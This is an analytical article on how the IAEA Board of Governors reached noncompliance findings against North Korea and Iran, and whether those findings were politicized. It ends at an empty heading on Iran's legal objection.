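# How the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran, Syria and North Korea in noncompliance, and the charge that its findings are political

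## How the IAEA decides that a state has broken its safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that the uranium and plutonium in those countries stay in peaceful use. The Agency's Board of Governors (the Board), made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has breached its safeguards agreement with the Agency; the inspectors do not. The Board can adopt a formal decision that a state is in breach, called a noncompliance finding, and can report the case to the United Nations Security Council.

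The Board has found six states in noncompliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2005 and again in 2025) and Syria (2011). In *Proliferation Alert!*, a study of every case up to that year, Findlay (2015) counted two more states, South Korea and Egypt, whose violations came before the Board but did not lead to a finding. Iran has maintained that the Board's decision to report it "had no legal basis", a claim that Goldschmidt (2009) set out to rebut in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. But Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspectorate, also thought that political considerations had swayed the Board in South Korea's favour. Both complaints are about politicization, meaning that governments let political interest decide a finding, its timing or its consequences when the evidence and the rules would give another result. Judging that charge requires knowing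 the rules, which are less detailed than one might expect.

### The treaty bargain and the inspections

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article III commits them to IAEA inspection in return. Article III does not require inspection of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), so they cannot face a case of the kind described here.

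The IAEA published the standard text for these agreements as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Iran's version, the *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, entered into force on 15 May 1974. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it controls them, solely to verify that none of the material goes into weapons. The state keeps accounts of its material, reports what it receives, produces, ships and loses, and gives the IAEA design information on its facilities. Inspectors audit those accounts against their own measurements and calculate how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area, with a margin of error.

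An audit of this kind works well on material that the state has declared, but it is much weaker at finding an undeclared laboratory. After inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places that hold no declared material. States choose whether to sign it. Goldschmidt points out that many more omissions count as breaches once the Protocol is in force. This matters when comparing cases, because two states that concealed the same activity can have broken different obligations.

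### Who sits on the Board and how it votes

Under the IAEA Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, elects another 22. Twenty of those seats follow fixed regional quotas, including five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, and three for Eastern Europe. The other two shift among the African, Asian and Pacific regions. The Board has 35 seats in all, so 13 members are designated.

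The routes differ mainly in how long a state can stay on the Board. A designated state serves for one year, and the Board can name it again each year. An elected state serves for two years, and the holders of the twenty quota seats cannot stand for the following term. The large nuclear powers therefore stay while most of the others rotate. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) announced eleven newly elected members for the term to 2027. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a state must belong to a regional group to hold a seat, and twelve IAEA members belonged to none as of September 2026.

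Good conduct is not a criterion for membership of the Board. When the Board designated its members for 2026–27, the European Union said it was unacceptable for Russia to hold a seat while violating Ukraine's territorial integrity, but acknowledged that the designation was based on the Statute (EEAS, 2026). A state also keeps its seat and its vote when the Board is considering its own case, as Iraq did in 1991.

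Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. A noncompliance finding needs a simple majority of those "present and voting", and at least 24 of the 35 members must attend. The Statute has no rule on abstentions, but UN bodies usually count only votes for or against as "voting", so an abstention lowers the number of votes a resolution needs. If all 35 members attend and 12 abstain, a resolution can pass by 12 votes to 11. A government that dislikes a resolution but does not want to defend the accused state can abstain, but this makes the resolution easier to pass.

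According to Findlay, the Board has a strong habit of seeking consensus, informally known as the "Spirit of Vienna", and governors vote only when agreement is plainly out of reach. Governments submit the texts they vote on. In November 2025, for example, the British ambassador introduced a resolution on Iran for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kitsell, 2025, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*). The IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, supplies the evidence but has no vote.

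### Five steps from the inspectors to the Security Council

The whole procedure stands in part of one paragraph of the Statute, Article XII.C. Goldschmidt divides it into five steps:

1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, the head of the IAEA, through the deputy in charge of safeguards.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of noncompliance.
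4. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

A single resolution can cover the finding, the call for a remedy and the report, or the Board can take them months apart.

In practice the process is much messier, especially at the start. An inspector who finds a gap in the accounts usually raises it on the spot with the plant operator or the national authority. If that fails, the matter goes up through the safeguards department, whose head gives the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies. Most have mundane causes such as broken equipment. The wording of Article XII.C requires the Director General to forward the inspectors' findings "thereupon", without discretion, but Findlay thinks this was never realistic. Directors General call in ambassadors, write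 to ministers and visit capitals to try to settle a matter quietly before it reaches the Board. When they do go to the Board, they may report orally first and in writing later.

In 2003 the Secretariat decided that it no longer had to use the word "noncompliance" in each report. Findlay approves, since this leaves the verdict with the governments that have to answer for it. But the decision allowed Iran to argue that the procedure had never begun, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was noncompliance. Goldschmidt replies that the word is irrelevant. The 2004 report on Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme, did not use it either. It described Libya as "in breach of its obligation to comply", which Goldschmidt thinks means the same thing. The text of Article XII.C supports him, because it refers to noncompliance which the Board "finds to have occurred". However,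 outsiders can no longer tell from a report whether the inspectors themselves think a state is in noncompliance.

The Board must report a state to the Security Council once it has found the state in noncompliance. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make that finding if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant it, even where the Director General has described a technical and legal breach. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting, so in September 2005 the Board was able to find Iran in noncompliance and put off deciding when to send the report.

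Once the Board has reported a state to the Security Council, the Council decides how to respond. It can ignore the report, issue a statement, demand cooperation, impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Board itself can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of nuclear supplies, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's rights of membership. According to Findlay, it has tended not to use these penalties for fear that the state would leave the Agency and perhaps the NPT.

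### Three legal grounds

The Board has three routes to the Security Council, of which Article XII.C is the best known. Each requires the Board to reach a different conclusion before it acts.

| Clause | What the Board has to conclude | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article XII.C of the Statute | The state has not complied with its safeguards agreement | The Board "shall" report, with no deadline |
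| Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement | The Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons | The Board "may" report |
| Article III.B.4 of the Statute | A question has arisen that falls within the Security Council's competence | The Agency "shall" notify the Council |

Paragraph 19 exists because diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons, is hard to prove. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a study of what "diversion" and "noncompliance" mean, explains that the negotiators did not expect inspectors to find a bomb and wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after it had used the tools available. The paragraph also covers material that a state never declared, since it refers to all material "required to be safeguarded". To protect the accused state, the Board must weigh how much assurance the inspections have already provided and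 give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. A state that refuses access loses this protection, and its refusal becomes a ground for the finding.

Carlson and Findlay disagree over the word "may". Carlson thinks it gives the Board the power to treat unresolved suspicion as noncompliance, and that the Board must report once it has done so. Findlay thinks the paragraph is deliberately more flexible than the automatic sequence in the Statute. Carlson relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants wrote in 1984 and experts from other countries reviewed. This is respectable evidence, but the IAEA's own records of the talks are not available to check it against. The plain wording somewhat favors Findlay's reading, since the drafters had the Statute's "shall" to work from and chose something weaker. Agreements on an older model, which now apply only to India, Israel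 and Pakistan, also use "may" at the corresponding point, as the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) shows.

A state that thinks a paragraph 19 finding is wrong has little recourse. The standard agreement sends most disputes to arbitration but expressly excludes these findings and any action the Board takes as a result. Disputes over how the Statute should be interpreted, though, go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails.

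The Board can invoke Article III.B.4 without accusing a state of anything. Findlay suggests that its drafters had in mind dangers such as a breakdown of the safeguards system, and that the Board could also use it when suspicion is strong but the evidence is not conclusive. In its 2005 resolution on Iran, the Board cited both Article III.B.4 and Article XII.C, declaring a breach and also flagging a matter of international security.

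### What counts as noncompliance

None of these documents defines noncompliance, and the Board has never tried to agree on a definition. The Secretariat's glossary calls it a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular. Specialists define it differently. Findlay uses the word for any breach, however small. Carlson reserves it for a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement and is grave enough to concern the Security Council. Goldschmidt argues that a failure to declare material or activities must count as noncompliance if it went on for a long time or if the state hid it on purpose.

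If a research institute forgot to report a few grams of uranium for a year, that would be noncompliance in Findlay's sense. Carlson would first ask whether the omission could fit into a path to a weapon, and Goldschmidt would ask how long it lasted and whether anyone concealed it. All three would agree that a hidden enrichment plant is noncompliance. Their differences matter in cases between these two, such as South Korea and Egypt. Goldschmidt is certain that both were in noncompliance, while Carlson thinks the facts could support the Board's milder outcome.

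The standard of proof is also unsettled. Carlson takes it to be the balance of probabilities, the usual measure in international fact-finding, and adds that undeclared material shifts the burden of proof to the state, which must then show an innocent explanation. The IAEA says, in a passage Findlay quotes, that neither compliance nor noncompliance can be proved absolutely and that it must draw reasonable inferences. Several people have proposed fixed criteria, but Findlay doubts that any wording would settle the ambiguous cases.

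### Where politics can enter

Rules this loose leave governments and officials room at four points.

The Secretariat helps decide which problems reach the Board for a vote. Carlson notes that it has settled less serious cases of undeclared material by itself. It also uses intelligence from member states, which choose what to hand over and are probably less forthcoming about their allies than about their rivals.

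The Director General wrote in his reports on Iran and Libya that they had breached their "obligation to comply", while in his reports on South Korea and Egypt he described failures to report. The Board can likewise either adopt a resolution that declares noncompliance or express concern in a chairman's summary.

The Board has no deadline for acting on a case, so it can wait while diplomats negotiate. It decided to report Iran to the Security Council 27 months after the Director General's damaging report of November 2003.

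A finding of noncompliance can lead to sanctions, but does not always. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended it for giving up its programme.

The Board's discretion does not prove that its findings are political. When it gives a cooperative state more time, it may simply be doing what paragraph 19 requires. To prove the charge, a critic has to show that the evidence and the rules pointed to a different result. That is hard because the rules do not define noncompliance or set a deadline, and so exclude few results. The charge is hard to refute for the same reason. Comparing cases is the best remaining test, but it works only where the breaches were alike.

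### The first precedents: Iraq and Romania

In Iraq's case, the Security Council acted before the IAEA had verified any breach, reversing the usual order. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to disarm based on reports from member states. Inspectors with exceptional powers then uncovered undeclared weapons work. In July the Board found Iraq in noncompliance by 31 votes to one, with Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining. Iraq, which held a seat at the time, cast the vote against. All five permanent members of the Security Council had sponsored the resolution, so the Board was reporting to them something they already knew. The case set a precedent that the Board could make a finding, but it showed little about how the Board would behave when the great powers disagreed.

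In April 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection after discovering that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes. Hans Blix, then Director General, reported to the Board orally in June. In a statement, the chair recorded noncompliance by the "former regime" and asked Blix to inform the Security Council "for information purposes". Findlay's account mentions no vote. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit the old one. The Board had the case reported to the Security Council despite the trivial amount of plutonium because Romania did not object. In 2004, by contrast, the Board noted in South Korea's favour that the quantities of material had not been significant.

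## North Korea, 1993: a finding built on samples and satellite images

North Korea's government denied the charge of noncompliance and could resist it. Iraq, by contrast, had just lost a war when the Board found it in noncompliance, and Romania's new government had reported the country's noncompliance itself. The inspectors based their case against North Korea on laboratory results and American satellite images, and North Korea objected above all to the images.

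### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. It then had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force but did so only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name). On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and facilities. Until then the Agency had officially known of little more than a small Soviet-supplied research reactor. The list added a graphite reactor that North Korea had built at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and two much larger ones under construction. It also included a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really an unfinished reprocessing plant. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium, which can be used in a weapon, from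 used reactor fuel.

North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel at the plant only once, in spring 1990, using damaged rods from the graphite reactor. Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* puts the declared amount at 62 grams of separated plutonium, out of about 90 grams in 86 broken rods. Officials also mentioned a few grams from an experiment in the 1970s. These amounts are far too small for a bomb, and the NPT allowed North Korea to have them as long as it declared them. The inspectors had to establish whether North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

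### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled the purified plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. In July 1992 the results began to conflict with the declaration.

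Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how the wipes dated the work. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the americium then builds up again at a known rate. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample, P the number of plutonium-241 atoms still left and T the half-life, the time since purification is very nearly

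t = T × log₂(1 + A/P)

One year after purification, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. There are about 10 after two years and 16 after three. The wipes indicated separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, all the wipes should have given roughly the same age. The ratio shows when someone purified the plutonium, but not how much they purified.

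The waste did not match the plutonium either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same proportions. At Yongbyon the proportions differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The inspectors also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed and therefore held more plutonium. In an informal briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that do not match, which meant there had to be another pair somewhere.

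The inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it admitted, the missing plutonium would be a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken extra rods out of the graphite reactor, the missing amount could be several kilograms. The inspectors could not tell from the samples which explanation was right.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements. They seem right, since mixing in old material can make a sample look older but not younger, so it cannot produce a date of 1991.

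### The two suspected waste sites

The waste from separating plutonium is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. If inspectors could find and sample the missing waste, they could work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, including undeclared ones. In September 1992 two of them went to a building near the reprocessing plant and saw a single storey with some military equipment in it. They also visited another site and concluded that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

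That autumn the United States gave the Agency satellite images taken over several years. In the early ones the building had two storeys. In later ones, someone had piled earth around the lower storey so that it looked like solid ground. Two trenches ran between the building and the reprocessing plant, as if for pipes.

Other images showed an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a layout typical of waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. The Agency knew of a very similar one outside Baghdad. Later images showed the site covered with earth and trees, and the road to it gone. Blix dated this to autumn 1992, but a US official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before the inspections began. If Blix was right, North Korea hid the outdoor site while inspectors were already asking about the missing waste.

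### The special inspection and the February resolution

Blix first asked for another informal visit, with permission to take samples, because he thought North Korea would find this easier to accept than a formal demand. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had used information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection.

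The safeguards agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), lets the Agency ask for a special inspection, which can reach places that routine inspections do not cover, when it considers a state's information inadequate. The two sides must consult, and access normally requires the state's agreement. But if the Board decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even during a dispute. Blix therefore needed the Board's support. The Agency had never before sought a special inspection of an undeclared site. Time's *Bomb Brigades* attributed its new firmness to a wish to avoid another embarrassment like Iraq, where it had missed a weapons programme.

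The Board met from 22 to 25 February, partly in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards data. Experts from the Secretariat explained the discrepancies to the governors and showed them the satellite images. Fischer thinks the images convinced the Board and set a useful precedent for the IAEA's access to national intelligence. On 25 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2636 without a vote. In it the Board declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

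The word "noncompliance" does not appear in the resolution. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) argues that the Board left it out to avoid escalation, since a finding of noncompliance would have sent the case to the Security Council. This is plausible, but the paper gives no source for the motive. A simpler explanation is that the Board had not yet made any demand of North Korea under the "essential and urgent" clause, so North Korea had not yet defied one.

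### Withdrawal and the finding of 1 April

North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors because the United States and South Korea had resumed a large military exercise called Team Spirit and North Korea was in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It accused the Agency of acting on intelligence that the United States had fabricated, and warned that if North Korea opened one military site, the Americans would demand another the next day.

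Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect. On 18 March the Board confirmed this, again without a vote, and expressed full confidence in him and the Secretariat. The next day Blix told Pyongyang that without access he would have to report noncompliance at the end of the month. He also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during an inspection, provided the inspectors could still take samples. North Korea said it was ready to consult about safeguards in general, but that special inspections "could not be a matter of discussion".

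On 1 April 1993, 51 days after the formal request for an inspection, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reports that China and Libya voted against and four states abstained. In the same resolution (GOV/2645), the Board made a separate finding under paragraph 19 that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons.

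The Board relied on a report in which Blix listed the articles that North Korea was breaching, all of which concerned cooperation and access. North Korea had refused the special inspection, and since March it had refused ordinary inspections too. The Board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. Seven months later, Blix still said that the Agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material to weapons, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

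### The Security Council and the Agreed Framework

On 11 May the Security Council adopted resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and to comply with its safeguards agreement, but Mutalov points out that "calls upon" does not create a binding obligation. The Independent reported that the drafters worded the text carefully to avoid a Chinese veto and did not mention sanctions.

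On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. But in August it still let inspectors carry out only part of their work. In September, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), its negotiators demanded that the Agency apologise, cancel its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account.

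The graphite reactor offered another way to check the declaration. North Korea claimed that nearly all the original fuel was still inside. When it prepared to refuel the reactor in spring 1994, the inspectors asked to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. By measuring them, the inspectors could have established whether the rods had been there since the reactor started in 1986 or whether North Korea had replaced some. North Korea refused, and unloaded the fuel so fast that by 2 June the inspectors could no longer select the rods they needed. It offered to let them sample rods from the storage pond instead, but the inspectors could not have told which part of the core those rods came from.

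On 10 June the Board cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later, though it remained bound by its safeguards agreement. The United States proposed UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. Their meeting led to new negotiations and, in October 1994, to a bilateral deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States agreed to organise the financing and supply of two modern power reactors, costing about $4 billion, and to arrange deliveries of heavy oil in the meantime.

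North Korea did not have to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Observers took this to mean that inspectors would wait at least five to seven years to see the two waste sites. As Fischer describes it, the United States decided that it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as it separated no more. The decision was political and perhaps sensible, but it meant that the United States, which had supplied the satellite images, agreed to leave the Board's February 1993 demand for "urgent" access unmet for years.

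### The second report, in February 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down in 2002, after American officials said that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it declared its immediate withdrawal from the NPT, arguing that 89 days of its notice period had already run in 1993. Mutalov writes that almost nobody accepted this reading of the treaty.

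On 12 February 2003 the Board declared North Korea in "further noncompliance" and reported it to the Security Council again. *North Korea Nuclear Issue Sent to U.N. Security Council* (Aita, 2003) described the vote as overwhelming. Director General ElBaradei said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had left the Agency no way out, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). By Mutalov's account, the Council expressed concern but did not impose sanctions, in order to leave room for diplomacy. It imposed them in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

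### Did American intelligence taint the finding?

North Korea had reason to distrust the satellite images. They came from a government with which it considered itself at war, and the Board examined them in closed session. The Agency replied that its own analysis had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, and that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The discrepancies did appear first, in July 1992, and the images reached the Agency that autumn.

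Even so, the case depended partly on American intelligence. The samples showed that something was missing but not where it was, and without the images the Agency would have had much weaker grounds for demanding access to those two sites. Some of the laboratories were American too, but this matters less than it might seem, because in its technical explanations, such as the mixed waste, North Korea accepted the measurements and disputed only what they meant.

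An inspection would also have tested the images. Inspectors would have found out if the building had no basement or held only military stores, and that would have embarrassed the United States. A state that fears attack may want to keep foreigners out of its bases whatever is in them, so North Korea's refusal does not prove guilt. But Blix had offered to protect military secrets, and inspection would be pointless if a state could exempt any building by calling it military.

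North Korea also complained of a double standard, because the Agency would not inspect American nuclear bases in South Korea. The NPT exempts the recognised nuclear powers from inspection, so this complaint is about the treaty, not about how the Board applied it.

The plutonium question remained open. In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records, and according to Lewis, American officials found no evidence in their initial review that it had secretly extracted plutonium before 1992. Albright, who in 1994 had thought it might have 6 to 13 kilograms, said the records were consistent with North Korea's account and would be extremely hard to forge. The evidence against that account is the number of discrepancies, the camouflaged site, and a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989 during which North Korea could have removed fuel. The CIA estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium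 for one or two bombs. The State Department's analysts dissented, and the estimate may have been too high. Even if it was, the Board's finding would stand, because it concerned the refusal of access, which North Korea had announced itself.

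## Iran, 2003 to 2006: a finding delayed for diplomacy, then sent to the Security Council

Unlike North Korea, Iran let the inspectors in, and in October 2003 it admitted in writing to undeclared nuclear work going back to the 1980s. But the Board took another 23 months to find Iran in noncompliance, and four more to report it to the Security Council. Iran has cited the delay as proof that the finding was political.

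### What Iran had not declared

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Member states had been passing similar suspicions to the Agency since the early 1990s, but Findlay writes that the group's allegations were specific and public enough for the Agency to act on. ElBaradei asked to visit that autumn, but Iran put him off until February 2003, then admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors or about 90 per cent for weapons. Iran planned to enrich uranium at Natanz by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges.

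Iran had a fair argument that building Natanz in secret was legal. Under its arrangements with the Agency, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Other states had agreed to report a plant as soon as they planned it, but Iran did not accept this stricter rule until 2003. The case against Iran therefore concerned nuclear material that it had already used elsewhere.

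Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran said the particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had imported. In September 2003 the Board gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures, calling this "essential and urgent", the phrase the Board had used against North Korea. Iran confessed to much more in a letter of 21 October. It said it had kept quiet because it feared that foreign governments would widen sanctions and deny it peaceful nuclear technology, and it asked the Agency to bear this in mind.

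ElBaradei reported the results to the Board on 10 November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. The main undeclared activities were these:

| Activity | Period | Nuclear material | Iran's earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centrifuges at Kalaye Electric | 1999 and 2002 | 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride | The gas had leaked from its cylinders |
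| Enriching uranium with lasers | 1999–2000, and October 2002 to early 2003 | 30 kg of uranium metal | One of the laboratories had worked on laser fusion and spectroscopy |
| Separating plutonium | 1988–1992 | 7 kg of irradiated uranium dioxide, of which Iran processed 3 kg | Iran had written the uranium off as lost in processing |
| Converting uranium into other chemical forms | 1981–1993 | Kilogram quantities | Iran had never tested the most difficult steps |

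Iran began its last laser experiments two months after the press conference in Washington, then dismantled the equipment in May 2003 and moved it into storage. It had also failed to give the Agency design information on the laboratories involved.

ElBaradei wrote that Iran had concealed many of its activities, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement, and had continued to do so until the previous month. He added that most of the breaches involved limited quantities of nuclear material but concerned the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, and that there was "no evidence" to date of a link to a weapons programme. The Board did not need such evidence to find noncompliance, because a state must declare its nuclear material whatever its purpose.

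### The bargain with the E3

On the day of Iran's letter, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were in Tehran. Iran promised them that it would sign the Additional Protocol and voluntarily suspend enrichment and reprocessing. The ministers replied that doing all this "should enable the immediate situation to be resolved by the IAEA Board". According to Goldschmidt, people understood this to mean that the E3 would not seek to send Iran's case to the Security Council in November. Iran confirmed both promises on 10 November, the day ElBaradei issued his report, and signed the Protocol in December.

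Goldschmidt thinks these promises were the main reason the Board did not report Iran that month. Under a draft of the November resolution, which Iran Watch published as *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the Board would itself deal with the past failures "as long as the active cooperation of Iran continues". On 26 November the Board deplored Iran's "past failures and breaches" but did not find it in noncompliance. It decided to meet at once if further serious failures came to light.

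The United States had been lobbying for a finding since June. It had accepted the September deadline because other members wanted to give Iran "a last chance to stop its evasions", as the US ambassador put it in Scoop's *U.S. Urges IAEA resolution on Iran's nuke program* (2003). Other governments had just watched the United States invade Iraq and feared it would invade Iran too. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT that January, and ElBaradei worried that Iran might follow if the Board pressed it too hard.

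Under the bargain, inspectors got wider access and Iran stopped enriching, neither of which a finding alone could have achieved. But the Board left a well-documented breach without a finding, and any later finding depended largely on whether Iran kept up a suspension it had no legal duty to maintain.

### How the bargain failed

In February 2004 ElBaradei reported that Iran had left details of its centrifuge research out of its supposedly full disclosure. That summer Iran told the Agency that it intended to resume enrichment-related work and the production of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In November it reached a second agreement with the E3, in Paris, and extended the suspension to its conversion plant at Esfahan, which makes the gas from uranium ore concentrate.

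The two sides still disagreed about enrichment. Langenbach writes in an issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the E3 wanted "objective guarantees" against military use and urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether. Iran insisted on its rights under Article IV of the NPT. On 1 August 2005 it decided to restart the Esfahan plant. According to BASIC (2018), a security think tank, the E3 immediately decided to back the American plan to take Iran to the Security Council. On 11 August the Board called on Iran to restore the full suspension, but Iran did not.

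### The finding of September 2005

On 24 September 2005 the Board adopted resolution GOV/2005/77, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The Board found in the first paragraph that Iran's "many failures and breaches of its obligations to comply", as detailed in the November 2003 report, constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. It found in the second that Iran's history of concealment, and the resulting lack of confidence that its programme was peaceful, raised questions within the Security Council's competence, which is the wording of Article III.B.4 and does not require a breach.

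The Board had known for 22 months about every breach it cited in its finding of noncompliance. Iran broke its promise to the E3 by restarting Esfahan, but this did not violate its safeguards agreement, and the Board described the suspension as "voluntary" and "non legally binding".

The Board then put off the report, saying it would address the "timing and content" later. It urged Iran to restore the suspension, ratify the Additional Protocol, reconsider a planned heavy-water reactor and give inspectors more access than its safeguards agreement or the Protocol required. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) later said that the Board had delayed the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy.

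Twenty-two members, including India, voted for the resolution, and 12, including Russia and China, abstained. Only Venezuela voted against it. If all the abstainers had opposed the resolution, it would still have passed, 22 to 13.

### The report to the Security Council

Over the winter Iran resumed work on enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran would not suspend this "research work". On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained.

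The British foreign secretary welcomed this as a significant improvement in the international consensus, despite the changed composition of the Board (Straw (2006), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Resolution on Iran*). The vote lists support him. Ten seats had changed hands since September. Five of the departing members had voted in favour then, and the same number of new members voted in favour this time, so the turnover did not change the number of votes in favour. The five additional votes all came from states that had abstained in September: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen.

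Russia and China could each have vetoed any resolution in the Security Council, so their support mattered more than the size of the majority. The Board also left more time for talks by putting off any UN action until after its next meeting in March, as DW reported. Iran responded by announcing an end to its voluntary cooperation under the Additional Protocol.

The Council began cautiously, with a statement by its president in late March. The statement called on Iran to take the steps the Board had asked for, especially a full suspension of enrichment, and requested a report from ElBaradei within 30 days. In July, the Council made the suspension mandatory in resolution 1696. Iran had been free to withdraw its earlier promise to suspend enrichment, but its refusal to suspend now breached a Security Council resolution.

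Iran kept enriching uranium, and in December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which imposed the first sanctions. These banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes. The Council added sanctions in resolutions 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010). According to the UK government, the European Union implemented the first two sets and in some areas went beyond them. In resolution 1929 the Council affirmed that Iran "shall, without further delay" take the steps in the Board's February 2006 resolution (UN Security Council, 2012).

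### Iran's legal objection

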